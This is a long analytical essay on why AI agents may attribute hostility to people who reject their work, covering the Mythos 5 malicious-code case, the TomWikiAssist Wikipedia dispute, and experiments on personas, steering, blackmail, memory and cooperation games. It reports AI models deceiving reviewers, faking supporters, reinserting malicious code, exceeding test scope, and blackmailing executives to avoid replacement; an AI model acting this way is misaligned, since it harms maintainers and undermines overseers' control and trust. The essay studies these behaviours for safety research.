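The protest was a misreading only if Mythos 5 believed the warning was unjustified. But Mythos 5 had written the malicious code itself, and in the institute's recreation it reasoned about how to disguise the harmful part, so it had enough information to recognise that the warning was accurate.

The model's other actions around the protest also fit a tactic better than a sincere reaction. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that when a human reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake" and appeared to fix them while trying to put the malicious code back. Admitting a mistake and calling a warning unfair are contradictory as sincere reactions to the same criticism, but both make sense as ways to get the code approved, which was also the purpose of the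 invented supporter.

The model apparently thought it was in an authorised exercise, but the warning would still have been fair in one, because a simulated maintainer who spots malicious code is only playing the defender's part well. The model's belief is therefore weak evidence that its protest was sincere.

So the protest was almost certainly a tactic, like the negotiating agent's displays of anger, though the model could also have thought the maintainer was hostile. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the model believed the maintainer was a real person, but not whether it saw the maintainer as hostile. The best evidence of that would be the model's private reasoning between the warning and its reply. In the quoted words, the model disputes the fairness of a warning but accuses nobody of malice, so the protest is milder than anything in the matplotlib agent's posts.

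This case is a likely false positive for anyone trying to detect hostile attribution from what agents write. "I don't think your warning is fair" reads like a grievance, and a classifier given only the comment couldn't detect that the agent knew the warning was fair. Checking the complaint against the agent's earlier actions would reveal the mismatch.

The institute's tests also suggest how different models might interpret a refusal. Järviniemi's team ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges in which a similar attack on an outsider was possible, and examined why the models held back when they did. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical barriers, such as being unable to create an account. The other five mostly reasoned that the attack was out of scope or harmful. Opus 5, for example, described one such attack as "categorically out of scope and not something I will do."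 A model that holds back mainly because of practical barriers may treat a maintainer's "no" as another obstacle to get around, and could do so without forming any opinion of the maintainer.

### The agent that called its block fair

The Wikipedia dispute is closer to the matplotlib one, because this agent was also trying to contribute something useful. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account. In the first week of March 2026, an account with that name began editing Wikipedia and created several new articles, mainly on AI safety and forecasting. On 6 March, volunteers who check new articles flagged its writing as AI-generated. The account soon disclosed that it was an AI agent built with Claude and OpenClaw, the free software that also ran the matplotlib agent. It promised on its user page to verify everything it added.

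Wikipedia's rules nevertheless forbade what it was doing. The Wikipedian cites a rule against using AI to write new articles from scratch, but Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* says the account was blocked for running automated editing scripts without approval. One editor stopped the agent by posting a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features. Another editor then blocked the account.

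The agent accepted the block. In a blog post of 12 March, which Gizmodo quotes, it wrote that it hadn't applied for approval and had been editing at scale, and concluded "I got blocked. Fair". The matplotlib agent's first hostile post did not identify a rule, acknowledge breaking it or accept the penalty.

The trouble started less than a week after the block, when the editor who had imposed it asked the agent what its purpose had been. Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own discussion page, and the agent replied there at length, naming the person it said was its operator. Another editor posted the stop string again, but this time it didn't work, apparently because the operator had since changed the agent's code.

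The agent responded with a complaint headed "Conduct concerns". It accused an editor of incivility, harassment and a personal attack, citing Wikipedia's rule on each. The block prevented it from filing the complaint formally, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider doing so. Administrators then removed its access to the discussion page as well.

After Wikipedia editors blocked it, the agent wrote a blog post called "The Interrogation", in which it again accepted the block but portrayed the editors as hostile and left out the complaint it had filed. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent objecting that editors had interrogated it about "whether I was real enough" to have chosen its own topics. According to the security company Malwarebytes, the agent followed its own rule of waiting 48 hours to calm down before publishing a complaint about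 its treatment.

### How much of the complaint was justified

The accusation of incivility was based on the word "clanker", a derogatory term for a robot, which the agent said an editor had called it. If the editor did, the agent had good reason to infer some contempt, at least from that editor, though a human might have shrugged off the remark as a joke.

The agent's harassment claim was about the stop string, which it called "targeted interference" with its ability to take part in a discussion. That description is accurate, since an editor did deliberately try to silence it. The agent's mistake, if it made one, was to infer ill will from deliberate interference. When an editor first used the string, the agent was producing articles that the rules forbade, so the editor had an obvious, ordinary reason to stop it. The second use is harder to defend, because the agent was answering another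 editor's question. But it had also just published a private individual's name, which may have violated Wikipedia's strict rule against revealing people's identities. An editor could have wanted to prevent more of that without feeling hostile towards the agent.

The agent's third and weakest claim was that asking who operated it was an attack on a private person. By The Wikipedian's account, the agent had volunteered the name. Editors also had good reason to ask who was running an automated account, because somebody has to answer for what it does. Malwarebytes quotes the agent as saying "The questions were about me", and it was right that they were not about its edits. But it seems to have taken a question about accountability as a challenge to its standing as a contributor.

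TomWikiAssist understood the rule correctly but read too much into the actions of at least some of the people enforcing it. The matplotlib agent didn't separate the decision from the person who made it, and attributed the closure itself to a maintainer's insecurity. An evaluation limited to whether an agent thought a block was justified would have given TomWikiAssist a good score and missed its view of the editors.

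IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* mentions a post in which TomWikiAssist also criticised itself, suggesting that the block had exposed a "motivated reasoning failure mode" in how it dealt with Wikipedia's policies. This resembles the institute's diagnosis of Mythos 5, but it is only the agent's own account, and the agent continued to see the editors as uncivil.

It is also unclear whether the agent acted independently. Some Wikipedia editors wondered whether a person was behind the account, and The Wikipedian had received no reply from the presumed operator. The change to the code shows that somebody was maintaining the agent during the dispute. That person may have contributed to the complaint or only fixed a fault that kept stopping the program.

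A second suspected agent, an account called HermeneuticMind, appeared on Wikipedia in the same month and behaved differently. Editors reported it on 19 March for making AI-generated edits across many articles and ignoring warnings. It stopped editing, and they blocked it. The Wikipedian mentions no complaint from the account. It may have accepted the decision, but its operator could just as easily have switched it off, or it may never have read the messages.

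### Why these cases can't give a rate

HermeneuticMind gets one short paragraph in an article about TomWikiAssist, and might have received no coverage if that noisier agent hadn't come first. Agents that accept rejection quietly rarely make the news, so reports overstate how often agents react badly, though nobody has collected the data needed to tell by how much.

Let r be the share of refusals that an agent answers with a public complaint. Let a be the chance that such a complaint makes the news, and b the chance that a quiet acceptance does. Then

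share of complaints among reported cases = r × a / (r × a + (1 − r) × b).

Suppose that a is 10% and b is one in 10,000 (both invented).

| Refusals that lead to a public complaint | Complaints among the reported cases |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 99% |

A hundredfold difference in behaviour only changes the reported share from half to nearly all. With only a few known disputes, a reader couldn't tell the last two rows apart, and couldn't calculate r from the reported share without knowing a and b.

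The figure of nine in 43 runs is better in this respect, because the institute reviewed every run, not just the alarming ones. The rate is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs are treated as independent. But it measures how often Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a cyberattack test, not how often it protested a refusal. It also depends on the set-up. XenoSpectrum notes that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of its ten runs with the faulty instructions, a separate count from the nine.

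A usable rate for rejected code would have to be calculated from a sample of rejections. This is possible because GitHub's public record preserves each closure and anything the agent wrote below it. Annotators could review the 545 rejected agent pull requests in Nakashima's sample and record whether and how the agent replied to each rejection.

That sample would be too small to find rare attacks. Even if none of the 545 agents had replied with hostility, the true rate could be as high as about 0.55%, because zero events in n cases puts the upper 95% limit near 3/n. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 rejections. The full collection of over 930,000 requests should contain enough, but researchers would have to screen them automatically, and Rahman and colleagues found that automatic screening can miss a lot. Researchers would then need to correct the count against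 a sample that people had read.

Even a perfect count of replies on GitHub would miss some accusations, because the matplotlib agent and TomWikiAssist both made their longest ones on blogs. Researchers would have to search outside GitHub for posts that mention the maintainer or the project. The collection also ends months before OpenClaw came out.

Simulated refusals avoid these gaps, because the researchers see everything the agent does and can count every run. In the institute's 100 challenges, for example, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Opus 5.5 in none. A similar test that replaced the cyberattack with a harmless patch and a terse rejection would measure how often each model replies with hostility.

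Newer models often suspect that they are being tested. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, and recent Claude models frequently considered that someone might be evaluating their alignment. An agent that replies graciously to a maintainer it believes is fictional may not do so to a real one, so researchers would need to compare the simulated rate with the rate in real GitHub replies.

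## What makes an agent more likely to read hostility

Researchers can also use simulated refusals to find out why an agent reads hostility into a closure, by changing one thing about the agent while keeping the closure the same. Searches found no study that did this with a rejected pull request. In the closest experiment, Wu and Shi altered Gemma's internal activity until its ratings of Dr Bauer's intent to harm matched people's. This changed how much hostile intent Gemma attributed, but agents in ordinary use don't undergo such interventions.

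The more likely causes of an agent reading hostility into an ambiguous rejection are its persona file, emotion-like states inside the model, a blocked goal, its memory, and a trained tendency to agree with its user. Most experiments on these causes measured aggression, generosity or agreement. They can show what makes an agent behave worse after a setback, but they are only indirect evidence about the motive it attributes to the other party.

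### Persona files and assigned roles

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software behind the matplotlib agent, and four of them differed from a default agent only in their persona file. One of these four, "Contrarian", had an argumentative file and used 32.7 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared with 10.8 for the default agent and 7.7 for an agreeable agent called "Mirror".

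A short file can make an agent about three times as argumentative, though the study had only one agent per file and can't show how much two identical agents would have differed. The study also counted phrases of disagreement, including "but", "however" and "to be fair", which aren't necessarily hostile. Contrarian asked more questions and hedged more than any other agent, so it might well ask a maintainer for a reason before accusing anyone. The matplotlib agent's file included an instruction to stop hedging, which may be the more dangerous instruction.

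The choice of model also seemed to matter. With default files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 20.2 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the Gemini agent was prompted to follow its persona file, while the Claude agent was prompted only to engage with the platform, so the difference in prompts may explain part of the gap.

In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persona changes a model's choices as well as its words. They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split €40 and both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. Seventeen open models played both roles with personality prompts at five levels, from "You prioritize fairness and cooperation" to "You ruthlessly pursue your own interests". Proposers could offer an even split or keep €32, and responders always faced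 an offer of €8.

| Personality prompt | Proposers who offered an even split | Responders who accepted €8 |
|---|---|---|
| Least selfish | 91% | 69% |
| Middle level | 42% | 92% |
| Most selfish | 17% | 75% |

The personality prompts drastically changed proposers' behaviour but had little overall effect on responders' choices. Responders' acceptance rate rose and then fell, ending close to where it began. Their explanations, however, changed as much as their prompts did, with the share mentioning "fairness" falling from 89% to 9% across the five levels.

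A responder is in roughly the position of a rejected agent, since someone else has just treated it badly. But responders' choices are weak evidence that a combative persona would change only what a rejected agent writes and not how it behaves. A responder gives up €8 to punish the proposer, while an agent loses nothing by publishing an angry blog post. Ferraz and colleagues think that personality has less influence when the payoffs are explicit, and a closed pull request comes with no list of payoffs. The average also hides large differences between models. Five accepted every offer whatever their persona, while Qwen 2.5 rejected more offers as its persona became more selfish. Responders' choices shifted too when the researchers spelled out what each personality implied for the player's payoff.

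The game measures generosity and punishment. Nobody asked the responders why they thought the proposer had made such a poor offer.

### Changing what a model expects of others

Persona vectors allow a more direct test. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, they are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, and developers can use them to monitor or adjust a trait without retraining. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built one for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small and now old model. They had it answer 50 moral dilemmas under instructions to be altruistic and under instructions to be selfish, and took the difference in average activity. While the model played economic games, they added a multiple β of that difference:

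steered activity = original activity + β × (average for altruistic answers − average for selfish answers).

In a game where the model decides how much of $100 to give away, the average gift rose from $15 without steering to $55 at β = 3. Steering in the opposite direction had weak and erratic effects, and strong negative steering made some offers more generous. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be two ends of one scale inside the model. If the same is true of charity and suspicion, an agent that became less charitable wouldn't necessarily become suspicious.

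In a game where the other player had previously betrayed the model's trust, steering the model with a forgiveness vector made its explanations sound more forgiving but also made it send that player less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence cautiously and sent around $30. Together with the behaviour of Ferraz's responders, this is a good reason not to judge an agent's conduct by the tone of its reply.

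In their most relevant experiment, Sun and Zhang rewrote the games so that the model had to predict how generous or forgiving the other player would be, and built separate vectors for those expectations. These vectors changed the predictions more than the vectors for the model's own altruism and forgiveness did. An agent's view of other people can therefore change partly independently of its own conduct. This separation is necessary for hostile attribution to be a cause of aggression rather than the same thing.

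Predicting what a stranger will do next is different from judging why somebody did something. By Bayes' rule, an agent that expects little generosity from maintainers would be more suspicious of a bare "Closing." The experiment doesn't test whether low expectations have this effect.

### Anger, desperation and calm

In 2026, Anthropic applied the same technique to emotions. Its researchers found patterns of activity in Claude that correspond to emotion words such as "desperate", "calm" and "angry", and changed the strength of those patterns while the model worked through a fictional crisis. In the scenario, the model reads company emails showing that it is about to be replaced and that an executive involved in the decision is having an affair. According to IT Brief New Zealand, an earlier, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of such tests.

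The Decoder reports that the "desperate" pattern spiked while the model weighed its options and chose blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails. Strengthening the pattern increased the blackmail rate, and strengthening "calm" reduced it. This is evidence that the patterns affect behaviour, whether or not the model feels anything.

A moderate increase in anger raised the blackmail rate, but at high strength the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. In the terms psychologists use for children's aggression, the blackmail is proactive and the disclosure looks reactive. The attack on Shambaugh resembles the disclosure more than the blackmail.

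None of this is evidence about hostile attribution, because the emails make it clear that the company intends to replace the model, leaving no ambiguous motive to misread. To test whether anger makes an agent more suspicious, researchers would have to strengthen the "angry" pattern while the agent reads an unexplained closure, then ask it how likely it is that the maintainer was hostile. They should also include closures with a clearly friendly explanation. If anger raised the estimate for unexplained closures but hardly changed it for friendly ones, the model would resemble Dodge's aggressive boys.

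Such an experiment could easily go wrong. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know which texts came from which condition agreed that steering had changed the emotional tone as intended. But while steering towards joy left the text fluent, steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. A model in that state might make accusations against a maintainer that have nothing to do with the rejection. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine small models towards emotions including hostility, and all nine responded in the expected direction. The measured size of the response varied enormously between models, largely because of differences in the geometry of their internal activity rather than in the strength of their emotions. The same amount of steering towards anger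 therefore isn't equivalent in two models, so comparing their suspicion at equal amounts would be misleading.

### Blocked goals

The blackmail scenario comes from 2025 experiments. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes the original version, in which Claude controls a company's email account and learns that an executive plans to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. that day. A larger study then put 16 models from several developers in similar situations. As *Good Models, Bad Choices* recounts, each model had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness and learned that the company was changing its strategy and replacing the model. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed the threats to both the models and their goals, the harmful behaviour almost completely disappeared.

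That contrast is good evidence that a blocked goal can cause aggression, at least in models of that time. It is much weaker evidence about how agents respond to rejected code, because the researchers had closed off milder options by telling the models that the decision-makers were unavailable and wouldn't change their minds. An agent whose code is rejected can still ask a question or fix a different bug. The models also didn't need to think badly of the executive to act aggressively. Grok 3 Beta called its own plan "risky and unethical" and justified it by the threat and the lack of time. The plan was meant to gain leverage, so this is again proactive aggression.

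Newer results suggest that the effect of obstruction depends heavily on the model. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 often attacked an outsider and Opus 5.5 never did. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, hundreds of pull requests went unmerged, but no sabotage was reported.

Mythos 5's growing conviction that the maintainer was simulated is the best evidence that a blocked goal can distort what an agent believes about another person, though that belief didn't concern hostility. An experiment could check for the same distortion with rejected code by varying how much of the agent's remaining work the closure blocks. The closed request would be the agent's only remaining task in one condition and one of fifty in the other. The maintainer's words and the evidence about his motive would be identical, so an unbiased agent should give the same probability of hostility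 in both. A higher estimate when the request was the only task left would come from motivated reasoning.

Experiments on whether agents read hostility also need a condition in which nobody has wronged the agent. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four agents contribute tokens to a common pot over ten rounds and can punish one another. People sometimes punish generous contributors in such games, and one explanation is that they are retaliating for punishment they received. Models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters also punished the most generous players, but they did so from the first round, before anyone had wronged them, so someone who looked only at later rounds could have mistaken this for retaliation.

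### Grievances that survive the session

When a session ends, an agent usually remembers only what it wrote down. If it recorded just "the maintainer was hostile", it starts the next session with that conclusion but without the evidence needed to check it.

The danger is that the agent counts the same evidence again each time it reads the note. In the worked example at the start, hostility had odds of 1 to 49 and a one-word closing note doubled them. Suppose that the agent treats every rereading of its own record as another such clue. After n readings, including the original one,

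odds of hostility = 2ⁿ / 49.

After one reading, the agent puts the probability of hostile intent at about 4%. After five readings the probability is 40%, and after nine it is 91%, the threshold for a public accusation, even though the agent has learned nothing new about the maintainer. Real agents won't follow this formula, and a good one would stay at 4%, but the example shows that a small bias in each session can be enough to reach the threshold.

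*The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of repeated games, suggests that long records can make models more suspicious. Agents with no record of earlier rounds mostly failed to respond to what the other player had done. With a record of the last two rounds, most models cooperated much more, because they could respond to recent actions and repair trust. With longer records, many models cooperated less, and the paper's "Paranoia Ratio" measure rose. The proposed explanation is that old defections fill the prompt and form a pattern that the model continues, even when the other player offers a way back to cooperation. Some of that wariness may be justified, since the defections happened. A false note about a maintainer would be worse, because it would add a defection that never happened.

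Deleting an aggressive persona file may not undo its effects either. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave GPT-4.1-mini a file that described it as careful and aware of uncertainty, then replaced it with one that described it as concise and decisive. The agent accumulated memories under the second file, and Tallam then restored the first one but kept the memories. Another model scored the agent's answers to five risky business problems, such as how to handle a suspicious payment. The score for decisiveness was 2.0 at the outset, 7.0 with the new file and memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that survived was

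(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

By analogy, an operator who deleted "Don't stand down" from a persona file could still have a combative agent if its notes recorded earlier quarrels. But the experiment measured decisiveness, not hostility, and used only five test problems. Simulated users had also rewarded speed and confidence during the memory phase, so the restored agent may have been following their recorded preferences. The experiment could not show whether the decisive file mattered, because it did not include a careful agent that stored the same memories without ever having that file.

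Agents can sometimes edit the persona file itself. Because of the matplotlib case, Wilson and colleagues did not let their Moltbook agents do this. Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) allowed it in *MicroVerse*, a simulated world where 25 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 needed water to survive. Each agent had a permanent original profile and a copy it could revise after reflecting on its memories. The agents' characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless.

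Across nine runs, the agents added 111 moral rules to their profiles. The largest group, 27 rules, forbade self-deception, as in "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy," which is nearly the opposite of a growing grievance. But the reflection prompt showed each agent its two profiles and asked whether it had changed, which may have encouraged such self-examination, and many agents died before they could revise anything. Revisions were also rare. In three shorter runs, between one and five of the 25 agents changed their profiles, with more revisions when the agents reflected more often. Ng and colleagues recorded how the agents described themselves and caution that the agents' actions may not have changed accordingly. A model with a different character, or one that other agents had openly mistreated, might write something less admirable.

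### Taking the user's side

An agent can also pick up a hostile reading from the person it works for. If an operator writes "they closed it because they hate AI," the agent may accept that explanation because models are prone to agreeing with their users (sycophancy).

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven models giving personal advice affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. In an example from Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a user had pretended to a girlfriend to be unemployed for two years, and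 the model replied that the user's actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

That reply is charitable to the user. In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's perspective significantly less often than non-sycophantic ones. A model that leaves out the other person's perspective won't produce innocent explanations for their behavior. This is one plausible way for agreement with the user to lead to hostile attribution, but nobody measured whether it did.

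Cheng and colleagues did measure the effect on people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. Each participant dealt with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI:

| Conflict | Increase in feeling in the right | Fall in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined, with warm or neutral replies | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined, with replies labelled as human or AI | 43% | 21% |
| The participant's own, in a live chat | 25% | 10% |

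Neither a warmer tone nor the label detectably changed these effects. They were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. Every participant got an AI reply, so it is impossible to tell how much flattery reduced willingness to make amends and how much the more critical replies increased it.

Other evidence suggests some models are much less sycophantic. Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Company You Keep*, gave four models 192 messages from users who described manipulative, self-important or callous behaviour and asked for approval. Over 90% of the replies corrected the user, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never endorsed the behaviour. The open models did worse when the behaviour was only mildly questionable. Qwen3-Next endorsed 23% of the mildest cases and none of the most serious.

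By design, most users in this study had behaved badly, so pushing back was usually right, though less clearly so in the mild cases. One user answered truthfully when their parents asked about the siblings' spending, and wondered whether it was natural for the parents to trust the user's judgment more. Claude listed "red flags" in the message and suspected an unhealthy family dynamic. The study classes this as a good, corrective answer, but the user may only have been answering a question. Training a model to challenge its users in this way could make it less likely to adopt an operator's grievance, but also quicker to find bad motives in ordinary conduct.

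Sycophancy can't easily explain the matplotlib attack, if the operator's account is accurate. The operator gave the agent only instructions like "respond how you want", with no complaint for it to agree with.

### Familiar complaint or stable bias

An agent could also accuse a maintainer of hostility because texts about rejection often contain such accusations. Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and the internet contains many posts by contributors who felt shut out of a project. It probably contains far fewer by people who didn't mind having a patch declined, since they had no reason to post. A model writing a first-person blog post about a closed contribution might therefore tell a story about gatekeeping. On this hypothesis, the agent could attribute a hostile motive without estimating anything about the maintainer.

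No experiment has tested this directly. *The Memory Curse* offers some support because it explains lost cooperation in a similar way, as models continuing the pattern in front of them. But that pattern was made up of moves in the current game, not posts in the training data. The matplotlib agent's post fits the hypothesis well, with its accusations of gatekeeping, hypocrisy and insecurity. An agent that believed those accusations could have written the same post, though, so the post's style doesn't show whether the hypothesis is right.

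The two explanations make different predictions if researchers keep the closure the same and change what the agent has to do:

| Test | If the agent is continuing a genre | If it has a hostile attribution bias |
|---|---|---|
| Give only a probability that the closure was hostile | Estimate near the true rate | Estimate too high |
| Write an entry in a technical log instead of a blog post | Accusation mostly disappears | Suspicion persists wherever motive comes up |
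| Choose whether to help the maintainer on another task, with no text to write | Helps as often as after a merged request | Helps less often |
| Write a blog post after a closure with a clear, friendly reason | Often still complains | Complains much less |

The last prediction follows from Dodge's puzzle experiment. The first is the easiest to test, but it would need several wordings to guard against leading questions. Researchers could also use Wu and Shi's probes to check whether a model's activity carries a signal of malice just after it reads the closure, before it starts writing. If the signal appeared only after the model started writing the post, that would suggest that it came from the genre.

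Both explanations could apply to the same agent, one after the other. It might write an accusation because blog posts about rejection usually contain one, save the post in its notes, and treat the accusation as fact in the next session. The agent would then show no bias if tested right after the closure, but would show one a week later.

Researchers could rerun the matplotlib closure, removing one instruction at a time, to test whether the blog genre or the agent's persona better explains the accusations. If the accusations stopped without the instruction to blog but continued without "Don't stand down", the genre would be the better explanation. If "Don't stand down" also made the agent attribute hostility in its private estimates and in choices it made without comment, the persona file would have changed how the agent judged the maintainer, not just what it published.

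## Training and instructing agents to de-escalate

An agent that misreads a single closure may lose only one patch. When two parties interact repeatedly, one misreading can harm both of them far more, because each side reacts to the other's last move. Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets R = 3 points if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the other player gets S = 0. A "tit for tat" player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

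### How one mistake becomes a feud

Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes cooperate forever and each get 3 points a round. But if player A defects by accident, like a maintainer who closes the wrong request, B copies the defection in the next round while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting, so each alternates between 5 points and 0, an average of 2.5 a round.

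Only another mistake can end the alternation. Half the time, the player who was about to defect cooperates instead, and peace returns. The other half, the player who was about to cooperate defects, and both go on defecting until a further mistake restarts the alternation. In the long run, the players alternate in half of the rounds, cooperate in a quarter and both defect in a quarter:

average = ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

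Rarer mistakes make each phase longer but don't change these shares. Two players who chose their moves by tossing coins would also average 2.25. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) credits this result to Molander, who showed in 1985 that any amount of noise eventually has this effect. If each player errs in 1% of moves, though, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, so a short relationship may end before one occurs.

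People have the same difficulty. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that accidental errors made people cooperate less when their partner played strict tit for tat. Their example is an email that goes unanswered because the network is down. An agent whose pull request gets no reply can't tell whether the silence is accidental or deliberate.

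### How much to forgive

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied a more generous version of tit for tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q. After a mistake, the players need 1/q rounds on average to get back to mutual cooperation, so more forgiveness shortens feuds. But too much forgiveness lets a player gain by defecting on purpose.

One way to exploit a forgiving player is to defect once and then cooperate again. The exploiter gains T − R in that round. In the next round, the forgiving player retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the exploiter R − S. The trick doesn't pay as long as

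T − R ≤ (1 − q) × (R − S), which means q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

An exploiter could also defect in every round, getting T when forgiven and P otherwise. That averages P + q × (T − P), which is no better than the R points from steady cooperation as long as

q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

The highest forgiveness rate that respects both limits is

q = min[1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)] = min[1 − 2/3, 2/4] = 1/3.

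Grim gives a formula for the long-run payoffs of such strategies. With mistakes in 1% of moves, it produces these averages:

| Share of defections forgiven | Points per round for two such players | Points per round for someone who always defects against one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit for tat) | 2.25 | 1.07 |
| 10% | 2.91 | 1.46 |
| One third | 2.97 | 2.36 |
| Two thirds | 2.98 | 3.65 |

Forgiving even 10% of defections repairs most of the damage. Raising the rate from one third to two thirds gains well-meaning players almost nothing when they play each other, but it makes constant defection very rewarding.

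The best rate of forgiveness also depends on whom a player meets. Grim repeated Nowak and Sigmund's simulation, in which 121 strategies compete and the successful ones spread. Tit for tat eliminated the habitual defectors within 250 generations, and then gave way to strategies that forgave 10%, 20% and finally 30% of defections. But when Grim placed the players on a grid where they played only against their neighbours, the best rate appeared to be two thirds.

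Another remedy is contrition, in which a player who defected by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating. According to *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, generosity works very well against players who haven't adapted to noise, but contrition restores cooperation even faster among players who have. The Wikipedia agent's comment on its block, "I got blocked. Fair", was contrite in this sense, but its later complaint was not.

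The game is only a loose model of code review. Closing a request is often the right decision rather than a defection, and tit for tat copies actions without inferring motives. But because it doesn't depend on motives, an agent can forgive without knowing why the other party acted as they did.

### Language models in noisy games

Language models themselves often make errors when they play. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) had five models play ten-round games and matched each model's moves to the closest standard strategy. The models departed from that strategy in 7% (Grok 4.20) to 21% (GPT-5.4 Nano) of rounds. Some departures may have been deliberate, so the real error rate could be lower. If it were 20%, two players who forgave a third of defections would average only 2.56 points.

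Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested what happens when errors are common. Two copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and the software reversed 10% of their moves at random. In one game without messages, a player defected in round 6 to test its opponent. The two then retaliated in different rounds, much as two tit-for-tat players would. By round 20, each had concluded that the other "is unlikely to return to a cooperative strategy", and both defected until the end.

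In another game, the players could send each other messages. After two rounds of mutual defection, one wrote "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward", and both cooperated in the next round. Across all games between agents with no special instructions, the chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% without messages to 22% with them. The messages could help because agents without instructions to deceive mostly kept their promises, so a player could learn the other's next move from its messages instead of guessing from its past moves.

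Agents can also return to cooperation quickly without an explanation. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a test in which two agents each set a quantity, and a larger quantity hurts the other side. When the researchers forced one agent to take too much, the other retaliated. They then made the first agent take less than its share, and the other immediately went back to its cooperative quantity. This was a single demonstration, and one agent still had to concede first.

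Newer models can be more willing to cooperate after making an apology than after receiving one. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents what had supposedly happened in the previous round, let them apologise, and then asked for their next move. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised after defecting against a cooperative partner, and then cooperated 96% and 99% of the time. The wronged partners cooperated in 66% and 46% of those cases. After both sides had defected, both almost always returned to cooperation.

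The one-third limit derived above doesn't apply to those rates of 66% and 46%, because these games had different payoffs. The same formula gives a safe limit of 67%, 75% or zero here, depending on which of three sets of penalties the agents faced.

When Claude Opus 4.8 apologised for its own defection, it cooperated 73% of the time, compared with 41% when it didn't apologise. The models chose for themselves whether to apologise, so the apology may not have caused the difference. An apology from Mistral Large 3 was a much weaker sign that it would cooperate. It apologised even when the other player had wronged it, and in all 30 such trials without any earlier history, both players then defected. Anyone training an agent to de-escalate should check what it does after it sends a conciliatory message.

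### Teaching people to consider an accident

Attempts to change how people interpret provocation are a more direct precedent. *Reducing aggressive behavior and increasing motivation in school* (Hudley, Graham and Taylor, 2007) reviews BrainPower, a programme that Cynthia Hudley and Sandra Graham first tested in the early 1990s. The programme has twelve lessons for groups of six children, four of whom are aggressive.

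The children first learn to recognise signs of accidental, helpful and hostile intent. In one lesson, they spend two days on the playground as "intention detectives", collecting evidence about why other children act as they do. Next, they practise initially treating an unclear mishap, such as spilled milk, as an accident. Finally, they learn calmer responses.

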